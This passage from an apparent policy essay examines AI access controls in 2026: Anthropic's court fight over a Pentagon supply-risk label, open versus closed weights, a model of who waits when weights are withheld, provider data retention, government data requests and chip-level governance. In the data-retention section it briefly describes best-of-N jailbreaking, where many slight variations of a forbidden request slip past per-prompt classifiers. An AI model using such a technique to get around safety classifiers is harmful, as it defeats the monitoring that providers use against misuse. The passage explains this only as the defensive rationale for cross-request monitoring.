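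On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in its review of a designation under a 2018 law, which defines a supply chain risk more broadly than the law at issue before Lin. According to a Chinese news report, the court did not dispute the finding that Anthropic had no bad motive, but held that the 2018 law did not require one (杨, in *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫*). The majority also found no constitutional violation, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

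On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in late November it was still waiting for an answer. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Lin's order against the wider ban remained in force after the September ruling, but that ruling let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them.

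Ordinary customers could still use Claude after the designation, so it did not concentrate access to AI in the way the June directive did. It is relevant to the concentration argument as evidence of how officials may use their power over AI companies. If Lin is right, senior officials claimed a security risk to punish a critic, which is a reason to be skeptical when the same administration asks people to trust its judgment about who may use a model. But her ruling did not concern the export controls and does not prove that officials imposed them for the same reason.

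### Who had access, who chose and by what rule

Critics of the government's actions objected that too few people had the best models, that officials chose who got them, and that no published rule bound those officials. These conditions often occur together but don't have to.

Before June 12, Anthropic chose the few organizations that had access to Mythos. Someone who mainly fears companies would have been just as unhappy then as later in the month. The June directive clearly excluded foreign nationals, but nobody knew how the government decided which models it covered or what a developer could do to have a model removed.

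The Pentagon case is almost entirely about discretion. Anthropic would have had much less to complain about if it had lost its government business under a published rule, such as a requirement that every supplier accept the same terms. Lin stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier, but she objected to the punishment that accompanied that choice.

All three complaints applied to the early release of GPT-5.6. The White House had approved the roughly 20 organizations that had the model, and Ball could not find out what standard the government was applying. An excluded company could not know whether it had been left out because it was careless about security, because it had offended somebody, or because the White House had not considered it.

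A critic who doesn't separate these complaints can propose the wrong remedy. Congress could replace the White House's judgment with a strict statute and still leave only 20 organizations with access. It could also let the companies decide who gets access, which would remove officials from the decision without making anyone's criteria public.

### What procedural safeguards would cure

Published criteria are the most direct answer to Ball's complaint. Developers would know what tests a model has to pass and what safeguards it needs, and outsiders could check whether officials treated similar models alike. A rule that allowed release whenever officials were satisfied that a model was safe would change very little. Specific criteria would limit officials' discretion, but they could still deny almost everyone access.

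The June order was only a partial step toward openness, because the process for measuring hacking ability is classified. There is some justification for secrecy, since developers could train a model to do badly on a test they had seen in advance. But the government could still publish the level of danger it was looking for and the protections it expected, and keep only the test questions secret.

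Outside audits would take part of the judgment away from officials. In 2025 Ball proposed that private bodies, authorized and overseen by the government, certify the safety of AI developers who volunteered. Certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. If several auditors competed, no single official could block a company out of spite. But developers would have a reason to look for the most lenient auditor, and the government would still have a good deal of influence because it could withdraw an auditor's authorization. Ball made the proposal before he joined OpenAI, which would have an obvious interest in how such a system worked.

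Time limits would help people without access more than the other safeguards would. If a restriction ends after 30 days unless officials justify renewing it, approved users get a head start rather than a lasting advantage. The June order already capped the government's voluntary early access at 30 days, whereas Trump's February order to stop using Anthropic's products was permanent. Officials can abuse a time limit by repeatedly renewing the restriction, so each renewal should require a stronger justification than the last.

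A duty to give written reasons would have helped Anthropic in June, when it had to guess what was wrong with its model. The Pentagon case is good evidence that reasons also matter to courts. Lin could identify retaliation largely because officials had put their complaints about the press into a memo. Officials who expect a judge to read their memos may learn to leave out such remarks. But they would then need another explanation, which a judge could check against the facts, as Lin did when the Pentagon changed its account of the technical risk.

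An appeal is valuable only if it is quick. Anthropic got its first court order against the Pentagon's measures in 17 days, which was fast for a federal lawsuit. The export controls lasted 18 days, so an ordinary lawsuit at that speed might have let Anthropic resume sales only one day sooner.

Courts may also defer to the government on security. In April the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war. A specialized tribunal with judges who hold security clearances and a deadline of a few days might do better, but Congress would have to create it.

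Who can appeal also matters. A developer whose model the government has blocked has lawyers and an obvious injury. A company left off a list of 20 approved users has no product to defend and usually receives no decision addressed to it. A foreign customer would struggle to bring a case in an American court and cannot vote for members of Congress, who write the rules. A fair hearing for Anthropic would have done little for either unless the law let would-be users apply for access and challenge a refusal.

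Such protections are usually weakest in emergencies. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's petition argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress had required in the 2018 law. He cited urgency, and the two judges in the majority let him. Lin considered much the same events and found that the government had shown no urgency that would excuse skipping a hearing. An emergency power may be necessary, since the response to a serious jailbreak can't wait for weeks of argument. But unless that power expires quickly and leads to a full hearing, officials can use it to avoid all the other safeguards.

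The safeguards would also have to cover every law that officials might use. The June order ruled out mandatory licensing, but ten days later the Commerce Department required approval under its export powers. Froman therefore wants legislation instead of more improvised use of old laws. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) similarly argues that clear limits are needed as urgently on the government's power to punish AI companies as on the companies themselves.

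### Procedure and key escrow

The Clipper chip came with most of the protections that critics of the June controls wanted. The government published the standard and invited comments. Police needed legal authority and the cooperation of two agencies to get a key, and had to erase it when their authorization ran out. Hundreds of people still wrote to oppose the scheme.

Some of them wanted better procedure, or at least more information about how the scheme would work. But for anyone who accepted Hughes's definition of privacy, the harm was that somebody else had the means to read their messages. Better rules could make officials less likely to misuse the keys, and a republican such as Pettit might accept rules that were strict enough, but no rules could give people back sole control over who read what they wrote. More procedure could even add to the danger that Abelson and colleagues described,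 because each extra office that handled keys gave thieves another target.

Opponents of AI controls could object just as firmly. Coin Center objects to any chokepoint that a government can use to deny people a lawful technology, and a tribunal would still be a chokepoint even if its rules were excellent. Howard thought a licensing board would be dangerous because of its position, whatever its members intended. People with these views have no more reason to accept a well-run access list than Zimmermann had to accept well-run key escrow.

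Most of those who objected in June did not go this far. Ball complained that nobody knew the requirements, EFF wanted evenhanded rules, and Anthropic supported a legal power to block dangerous models. A government could meet these complaints and keep the power to restrict AI, whereas satisfying Clipper's critics meant giving up the keys. The June objections are therefore easier to win, but they are weaker as objections to AI controls in general because they are mainly about controls that officials run badly.

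Fair procedures would not resolve the complaint that too few people have access to the best models. A company that loses a fair appeal still has to compete against rivals with better AI. To address that complaint, the government would have to give more users access, end the restriction sooner, or help other developers catch up.

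## How much concentration is due to controls and how much to cost

Whatever the government did, the cost of chips, data and staff would have kept most organizations from having their own frontier model in June 2026. AI controls are responsible only for the concentration they add.

### Cost at the frontier and just behind it

Three providers account for about 88 percent of American businesses' use of AI models through programming interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Its author works for Reflection, a company that builds open-weight models and would gain if that share fell. The figure also leaves out businesses that run models on their own machines. But controls can't explain much of the concentration, because apart from a few weeks in the summer of 2026, American businesses could use almost any model a provider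 would sell them, and most chose the same three providers.

Those suppliers need enormous amounts of computing power. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Laboratories seldom publish what they spend on training a model, so outsiders estimate the computation used. Epoch estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, though it labels this figure speculative. Moonshot used about 6 × 10^24, less than one-eightieth as much, for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released six months later. Yet the two models score almost the same on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

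This comparison suggests that much of the expense comes from being first. Later developers can use better methods and train on the outputs of stronger models. Cost keeps most organizations from building frontier models, but it is a much weaker barrier to matching those models half a year later. This supports critics of AI controls, because the cost of matching any given model falls over time, while a legal barrier stays in place until someone lifts it, unless it is written to change over time, as in the AI Diffusion Rule.

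The effects of chip export controls are hard to separate from those of cost, because the controls work by making computing power scarcer for Chinese developers. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) partly credits the chip controls with keeping OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. Their contribution is hard to measure because Epoch's record begins after the United States started restricting advanced chips, so it includes no earlier period for comparison.

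Chip controls may also have encouraged Chinese developers to publish their weights. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes China's support for open weights as a deliberate response to its shortage of computing power. Leading Chinese founders say this shortage has left the country about two years behind. If the paper is right, American controls helped keep the frontier in the United States but also gave China, its main rival, a reason to release models openly.

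### What published weights leave in the same hands

Some scholars doubt that giving models away spreads much power. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the best-known version of this case in *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters*, published in Nature in 2024. They accepted that people can examine, reuse and build on an open model, but concluded that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power in AI. They argued that a few companies would still own the data centers, much of the data and the main software tools for developing AI, and could profit from outsiders' work on their models.

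Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 article in the Wisconsin Law Review, trace the confusion to open-source software. With a program such as Linux, the source code is nearly everything. Anyone who has the code can inspect it, change it and share it, and the license can require that later versions stay open too. An AI system has at least eight parts:

- computing power
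- data
- source code
- model weights
- system prompts, the standing instructions that a provider gives a model
- operating records and controls
- applications
- human labor

The parts of an AI system can differ in how open they are and in which company controls them. A developer can publish its weights but keep its training data secret and leave users to rent chips from a handful of cloud companies. Nobel and colleagues therefore treat openness as a means to other ends. Opening one part might help small competitors or entrench a technology giant, so they want policymakers to ask which part is open, how open it is and for what purpose.

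A free model can be of little use without the hardware to run it. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 accelerators, the specialized chips used for AI, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026). A small hospital could download the model for free but would have to rent machines to run it. It would then depend on a cloud company instead of a model provider, though it could take the same weights to another cloud company if the first one treated it badly.

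A country can become dependent in a similar way. An essay in Lawfare, a site about law and national security, compares Chinese open weights with the subsidized equipment that Chinese companies once supplied for telephone networks abroad. Ethiopia came to depend on its network and took years to regain some bargaining power, and then only with the help of a second Chinese supplier. Unlike telephone equipment, weights don't need spare parts that a supplier could withhold. But a government that builds its services around one company's models will want the next version, and the company may not publish it.

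These are good objections to the claim that open weights will break up the power of large companies, but they are much weaker as reasons to restrict open weights. If a few companies already control the chips and the data, a rule that also lets them keep the weights to themselves concentrates power further.

Nobel and colleagues also worry that lawmakers who see openness as all or nothing are more likely to consider prohibiting it. They cite California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. In their view, developers of open-weight frontier models could not have met its requirements, because nobody can monitor or update copies that other people have downloaded. If they are right, a safety rule can add to concentration without banning open weights outright, because a closed laboratory could comply at some cost but a developer who wanted to publish its weights could not.

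### Prices, inspection and a way out

Users can benefit from open weights, most obviously through lower prices, even if the same companies keep leading the market. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, cites two studies that found open-weight models to be 70 to 90 percent cheaper than closed models of equal ability. One of them also found that open models' share of an online marketplace changed with their relative price and quality, as one would expect if they competed with closed models.

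The UK AI Security Institute found similar cost differences when it tested models' hacking abilities. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices and exclude the cost of staff and, for a company that runs its own copy of a model, the cost of machines.

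Cheap models also spread quickly. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models built from Alibaba's Qwen family. Their developers did not need access to Alibaba's data centers to adapt its models to their own languages or jobs. Widder and his colleagues could reply that all this work makes Alibaba more important. Both can be true, and whether the result is more or less domination depends mainly on whether those developers could do without Alibaba's next model.

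Open weights also make a model easier to inspect. Someone who suspects that an open-weight model favors a political party can run the same copy thousands of times and keep it for others to check, whereas a provider can change a hosted model between tests. AISI notes that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to the weights. But without the training data, it is hard to find out why a model behaves as it does.

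Open weights also give users an alternative when a government restricts other models. The day after the United States cut off access to Fable in June 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a license that lets anyone use it, and advertised that any company could run it on its own hardware. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen. An essay in Lawfare says the timing was no coincidence. Z.ai could not have trained a model overnight, so the directive can have affected only when it released the model and how it advertised it. Still, foreign customers who no longer trusted American suppliers had another choice within a day.

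For a republican such as Pettit, this protects even customers who stay where they are. The 88 percent figure suggests that few American businesses have left so far. They may be content, or moving may be harder than supporters of open weights suggest. An individual has a more limited choice than a business, because the largest models won't fit on an ordinary computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the frontier within a year. Such a user could leave a provider altogether, but might have to accept models up to a year behind the frontier.

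### How far open models trail the frontier

Epoch found that open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. For each day in that period, its researchers took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The average lag was six months if they counted an open model as having caught up only when its estimated score was higher. An earlier Epoch analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

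Epoch gives two reasons why its estimates may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. Closed laboratories also don't always release their best models, and Epoch can score only models with enough public results. The second reason matters more for the concentration argument, because the institutions that had Mythos in June were further ahead of everyone else than a comparison based on publicly available models would show.

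In July 2026, AISI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months in its tests through most of 2025. It warned that the newer result does not predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

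Later results were less encouraging for open models. According to Aspen Digital, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the newest closed models. In October, Epoch estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability.

Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the gap between open and closed models is narrowing. AISI's figures support this for hacking up to the middle of 2026, but Epoch's general index moved slightly the other way. The tests differ too much to combine into a single trend, but their results are fairly consistent in showing that anyone with enough hardware can have a model four to seven months behind the best one on sale. So as long as somebody keeps publishing open models, a leading company won't be the only one with a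 particular ability for long.

### Whether Chinese laboratories will keep publishing

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin notes, so the lag depends heavily on decisions in China. Some Chinese laboratories had begun keeping their newest weights private by April 2026. Epoch's database lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, from that month, as a hosted model only. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports the newsletter ChinaTalk's view that the laboratories would not be able to afford to train expensive models and then give them away. When a laboratory closes its models for this reason, users lose the open-weight alternative because of cost, without any government action.

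The Chinese government may also impose controls on AI models. In July, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreigners' access to their most advanced models. The strictest option was to bar public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank on security policy. By August, Cheung and Wang saw the government moving toward a tiered system. Developers could publish basic models freely, frontier models would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

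On October 16, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, with public comment open until November 15. The controls would apply when a model containing a restricted technology is deployed abroad, but not when foreigners use hosted models through apps, websites or programming interfaces. Technology that is already public would be exempt. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing rather than an exemption, so a laboratory might need permission to publish some future models. The state newspaper Global Times reported that the draft would ban exporting core technologies from large models trained on sensitive national data, and from AI agents that serve defense or critical infrastructure (Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026)).

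The Chinese draft is almost the reverse of the American order of June, which stopped foreigners from using hosted models. Foreigners could still rent Chinese models, which suits companies that want to sell abroad, but they might find it harder to get their own copies. Without them, they would still get low prices but would lose the protection against being cut off. CNAS said in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* that the draft signaled a potential shift in China's long support for open weights.

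Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that people have predicted such a shift since DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, yet Chinese laboratories have kept publishing. Beijing has good reasons to let them. Luong describes how wide use of Chinese models leads to improvements, which attract more users. But a tiered system could preserve most of this benefit while stopping the few releases that come close to the frontier, which are the ones that limit the leading companies' power.

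How much concentration an American control would add depends on whether Chinese laboratories keep publishing their models. If the United States banned the publication of powerful weights now, most of the best open models would remain available because their developers are in China. A ban on using Chinese models would affect American users much more. If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing, American open models would be the main alternative, and a ban on publishing powerful weights could make open models lag much further behind closed ones.

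### What a longer lag could mean

METR, which tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of task the best models can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures length by the time a skilled person would need, and most of its tasks involve software. If this rate continues, which I assume only for illustration, a model m months behind the best can handle tasks shorter by a factor of 2^(m/3.6).

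A lag of 6 months gives a factor of 2^1.67, or about 3, and a lag of 18 months gives 2^5, or 32. If the best model can do tasks that would take a person 24 hours, a model 6 months behind could do tasks that would take about seven and a half hours, and a model 18 months behind could do tasks that would take 45 minutes.

Suppose that cost alone would keep open models 6 months behind, and that a control adds another 12. Cost would account for a roughly threefold gap, and the control would multiply that gap by about 10. A delay of 18 days, the length of the June controls, would widen the gap by only about 12 percent. On these assumptions, a control that holds outsiders back for a year matters far more than a short delay, even if the short delay excludes more people.

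Being able to do longer tasks doesn't translate directly into more power. A law firm that needs a model only for hour-long work may not care that someone else's can work for a day, but a threefold gap may matter a great deal to an attacker and a defender on the same network. The calculation also applies a rate of progress on software tasks to lags that Epoch and AISI measured in other ways. It assumes that progress stays this fast, and if progress slowed, an 18-month lag would amount to a much smaller difference in capability.

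### Who waits when a developer withholds a model

A control may delay some groups much longer than others. Commey studies this with a mathematical model in which a laboratory has an AI system that can help both attackers and defenders. The laboratory can offer only hosted access, give selected defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with minimal restrictions. The model includes three groups of outsiders: sophisticated adversaries such as states and organized criminals, opportunistic attackers with few resources, and a large, scattered population of defenders.

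If the laboratory withholds the weights, sophisticated adversaries and defenders look for a substitute. They might build one, download a foreign one or buy access through a middleman, and adversaries might also steal one. Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate, λ, so its chance of success in the next month does not depend on how long it has already waited. The average wait is 1/λ. In his main example, λ is 0.95 a year for the adversaries and 0.70 for the defenders, so they wait about 13 and 17 months on average. He chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from data.

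The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Publishing the weights on the first day helps a group at that point only if it would otherwise still have no substitute, so if the capability is worth q to the group, its expected gain from publication is q × e^(−λt). After one year, the gain is 0.39q for the sophisticated adversaries and 0.50q for the defenders. If the capability is equally useful to both, publication helps the defenders more, because without it more of them would still have no substitute.

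Commey also adds up the time each group can expect to have the capability, giving later years less weight. With discount rate ρ, each group's total under restriction is λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)). This total rises with λ, the rate at which the group finds substitutes, so restriction gives adversaries more time with the capability than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster.

The result reverses if defenders are faster. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, publication adds 0.82q to the adversaries after a year and only 0.22q to the defenders. Publication also gives nearly the full q to opportunistic attackers who can't steal or build a model, because they have almost no other way to get one. Open weights therefore help poorly equipped criminals and poorly equipped defenders the most.

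To compare the four policies, Commey adds up the benefits of each year, subtracts the harm, and discounts the future:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) (b − H) dt − I

Here b is the yearly benefit, including privacy, competition and local control. H is the yearly harm, which includes opportunistic misuse and grows faster as adversaries pull ahead of defenders. I is a one-time loss, mainly because nobody can recall published weights. Commey first calculated W for his main example, then varied 13 of the inputs to produce 2,048 cases.

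| Policy | W in the main example | Share of cases in which it came first |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Head start for selected defenders, then publication | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

These shares depend on the range Commey chose for each input, so they are not probabilities. Hosted access came first in 32.3 percent of cases when he used wider ranges and in 7.7 percent when he used narrower ones. It came first in 38.2 percent of cases in the quarter of the range where opportunistic misuse was most severe, and in 2.5 percent in the quarter where it was mildest.

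Safeguards did well even though Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove them. They still deter some casual attackers, and in the main example this benefit outweighed the inconvenience to everyone else.

The best head start in the main example lasted 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed, so he warns against treating it as a recommendation. A head start protects people only if the chosen defenders put the model to use before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights become public. If defenders do this at a rate of μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance is:

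μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the adversaries' rate. In the main example μ is 2.5, so defenders need almost five months on average. A head start of 30 days, the maximum early access in the June order, would then succeed about 18 percent of the time. A head start of 1.72 years would succeed about 72 percent of the time, but it would also leave everyone else without the model for much longer. A government that wants short, fair restrictions may therefore find that they protect very little unless the chosen defenders work fast.

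The danger of concentrated power is an input to Commey's model, so the model can't show that concentrated power is dangerous. He counts provider surveillance, unfair refusals and political capture as lower benefits or as a one-time loss under hosted access, and he sets that loss to zero in the main example. Raising the loss from the bottom quarter of its range to the top quarter cut the share of cases in which hosted access came out best from 25.8 to 12.7 percent. A civil libertarian and a security official could reach opposite conclusions from the same equations because they disagree about the size of this loss and the harm from misuse.

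Measuring the other inputs could still be informative. Commey lists several that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated adversaries need to find a substitute, how many attackers could act only if a model were released publicly, and how often providers refuse to help with legitimate security work. He does not think laboratories' preferences can replace these measurements, since a company can profit from withholding or publishing a model regardless of the effect on other people.

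## Where AI controls threaten privacy directly

Commey's model includes surveillance by AI providers as one of several drawbacks of hosted access. Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation to train dissidents in the use of AI, considers it the main reason to defend open weights. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026), he imagines an activist in Iran, India or Thailand who has one night to plan a protest and can't finish without an AI model's help. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read what she types. A government can then ask the company for it, or a spy or dishonest employee can steal it. If she runs an open-weight model on her own laptop, no company receives what she types. Gladstein concludes that open weights are the only way such people can use AI without leaking information to the regimes they oppose.

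This is the 1990s privacy argument applied to a new tool, and Gladstein's evidence resembles Patrick Ball's from Guatemala. Over the past year the foundation has given AI assistants to dozens of activists. Some have built online museums for political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, and ways to communicate when a government shuts down the internet.

Privacy is harder to protect with a hosted model than with email. An email company can deliver an encrypted message without being able to read it, but an ordinary hosted model needs the unencrypted text, so the message has to be decrypted on the provider's server. People also tell a model things they would not yet put in a letter. *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (Gladstein, 2026) describes personal agents that book travel, contact people and learn about their user over time. Anyone who can read such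 an agent's requests can learn a lot about its user's life.

Gladstein overstates two things. He writes as if the leading American companies opposed open weights, although OpenAI and Google signed the July letter and Anthropic denies ever wanting a ban. He also promises the activist that nothing will leak, but police can still seize her laptop, as they seized computers from PGP users in the Balkans, and if her local model searches the web, other people's servers receive the searches. He is still right on his main point, that a ban on open weights would push her toward a company that can read her plans.

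### What happens to a request

After the provider's server decrypts a prompt, the model writes an answer while automated classifiers check the exchange for signs of misuse. The provider then deletes the exchange or stores it for a period that depends largely on the type of customer. Its staff may read what the classifiers flag.

Anthropic stores consumers' conversations for safety purposes, but "zero data retention" agreements exempted some of its business customers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* announced a change from June 9, 2026, the day the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic would keep every prompt and answer from these models for 30 days, even for customers with those agreements. The rule is an AI control that directly reduces privacy, because Anthropic adopted it for safety and customers who refused it could not use the strongest models.

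Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, for instance, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. A classifier that checks one prompt at a time may miss the pattern.

The rule came with limits. Anthropic's employees can read a conversation only if the classifiers flag it for potential serious harm or the customer asks in writing. Only a small group of approved reviewers can read these conversations, using software that prevents copying and records every access in a log they cannot alter. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless a safety investigation or the law requires keeping it longer. These are sensible precautions against a dishonest employee, but the automatic scanning that Zimmermann feared in 1991 is now routine, and the safety argument for retaining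 data depends on it.

Business customers wanted better terms, and both leading companies soon offered them. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing. Under this system, either the customer stores the conversations or OpenAI stores them under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests and send OpenAI only the category and severity of each alert. The customer receives the full alert and can share the conversation if it wants to appeal. The one exception is images that OpenAI's systems flag as possible child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for staff to review because the law requires it to report such material.

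Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) followed on September 1 and described a similar plan to move the stored data into cloud accounts that customers control. The company still wanted some monitoring, partly because criminals had stolen business customers' credentials, and such theft is hard to notice without watching for unusual traffic. According to *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the customers hold the encryption keys and receive the alerts directly, so no Anthropic employee has to look. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that by late November enterprise customers could keep their prompts and answers on their own servers.

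Anthropic thus went from requiring retention to promising an alternative in 12 weeks. This is good evidence that providers can monitor for misuse without keeping a readable copy of everything. But the companies designed these systems for banks, hospitals and other large organizations, so an activist with a personal account gets none of the new protection.

### Who can demand the records

A court can order a provider to produce records that the provider can read. OpenAI's policy, in force since January 2026, allows it to give user data to a government if the government presents valid legal process consistent with international human rights norms, or if OpenAI believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. The human rights condition gives OpenAI grounds to refuse police who are looking for a protester, but the protester has to trust the company to do so. Gladstein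 expects AI companies to comply with governments' requests in some countries to stay in business there.

Governments sent OpenAI 13 requests for the content of conversations in the second half of 2024 and 75 in the second half of 2025. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 for the first half of 2026. Requests for other account data grew about as fast.

| Period | Content requests | Non-content requests | Emergency requests |
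|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |

The total rose about elevenfold in 18 months, though user growth must explain part of that. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, affecting 84 accounts, but to only one of the ten emergency requests.

These are small numbers for a technology with more than a billion users. Even at the 2026 rate, governments would make about 300 content requests a year, compared with the roughly 1,000 wiretaps a year that American courts authorized in the early 1990s. But Zimmermann's answer to the wiretap figures still applies, because a government's political opponents can infer little about their own risk from a low average.

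Anthropic reported no government requests for the first half of 2025. In a later report, it explains that an American agency can ask it to preserve an account's data for 90 days while the agency seeks a warrant or other legal order. Deletion after 30 days therefore protects people only if no agency has asked Anthropic to preserve their data before then. Anthropic publishes its figures for US national-security requests with a one-year delay.

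Private litigants can also obtain conversations. OpenAI (2026) accepts civil subpoenas and promises to notify users before disclosing anything, where notice is legally possible and appropriate. In May 2025 a federal judge hearing The New York Times' copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve even chats that users had deleted, a duty that lasted until September.

A provider can also go to the authorities on its own initiative. OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to police in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), but gave no earlier figure for comparison. In the first half of the year it also sent 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material, about 160 times the number of government requests it received. Few people object to the purpose of those reports, but the company discloses far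 more information because of its own monitoring than because a government asked for it. These referrals don't need outside approval, unlike search warrants, which a judge must review before the police can use them.

### Checks on who the user is

The June directive against Anthropic showed how a limit on access can lead to demands for identification, because the company could not quickly tell which of its customers were foreign nationals. A provider that expects another such order has a reason to record its customers' nationality in advance, and it would have to ask everyone, including Americans, to find out who is foreign.

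Providers already check some identities for safety reasons. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that organizations might have to verify themselves before using its most advanced models through its programming interface. A representative had to present a government-issued ID from a country OpenAI supports, and one ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. The requirement makes it harder for banned users to return under a new name, but it also attaches a legal name to whatever prompts the company stores and excludes people without an accepted ID. Ball's testimony about anonymous remailers applies here, since a list of a tool's users can endanger them even if nobody reads what they wrote.

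A company could weaken the link between the name and the prompts by having an outside checker examine the document and issue a digital token, which proves that its holder passed the check without revealing who she is. Cryptographers have known how to build such tokens since the 1980s. But tokens would make it harder to trace an abuser from one account to the next, and Anthropic's reason for keeping data was to trace patterns of abuse.

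Customer checks by cloud companies would affect people who rent computers instead of using a provider's model. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The companies would collect names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, means of payment and IP addresses. They would also tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal exempted American customers from the identity rules, but companies would first have to determine which customers were American. Cloud companies with approved programs against abuse could also be exempted. The AI reporting duty was based partly on an order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

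The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips is narrower, but to follow it, a data center must learn where its customers have their headquarters and how much computing power they use. A company that rents thousands of chips loses little privacy this way, since most of the information is already in its contract. The loss would be much greater if a government extended such checks to small customers. A dissident who can't afford a powerful computer might rent one for an evening to run an open-weight model, and an identity check would link her name to the rental.

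### Checks built into chips

Governments could also require the chips themselves to report how people use them. Gomes favors this approach because model weights are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects made by a handful of manufacturers. One proposal, FlexHEG, would enclose each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that could measure the chip's work and enforce rules.

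Gomes suggests starting with three rules. Chips would produce a signed record of every training run above a set size, listing the amount of computation and the identity of the hardware. The most capable models would run only on approved machines, to prevent unauthorized copying. Each chip would also check in periodically with a licensing authority and lose some of its abilities if it didn't. The authority would receive conclusions, for example that a run had stayed below a certain amount of computation, without seeing the weights or the training data. A chip without an internet connection could use a locally verified license that somebody renews periodically.

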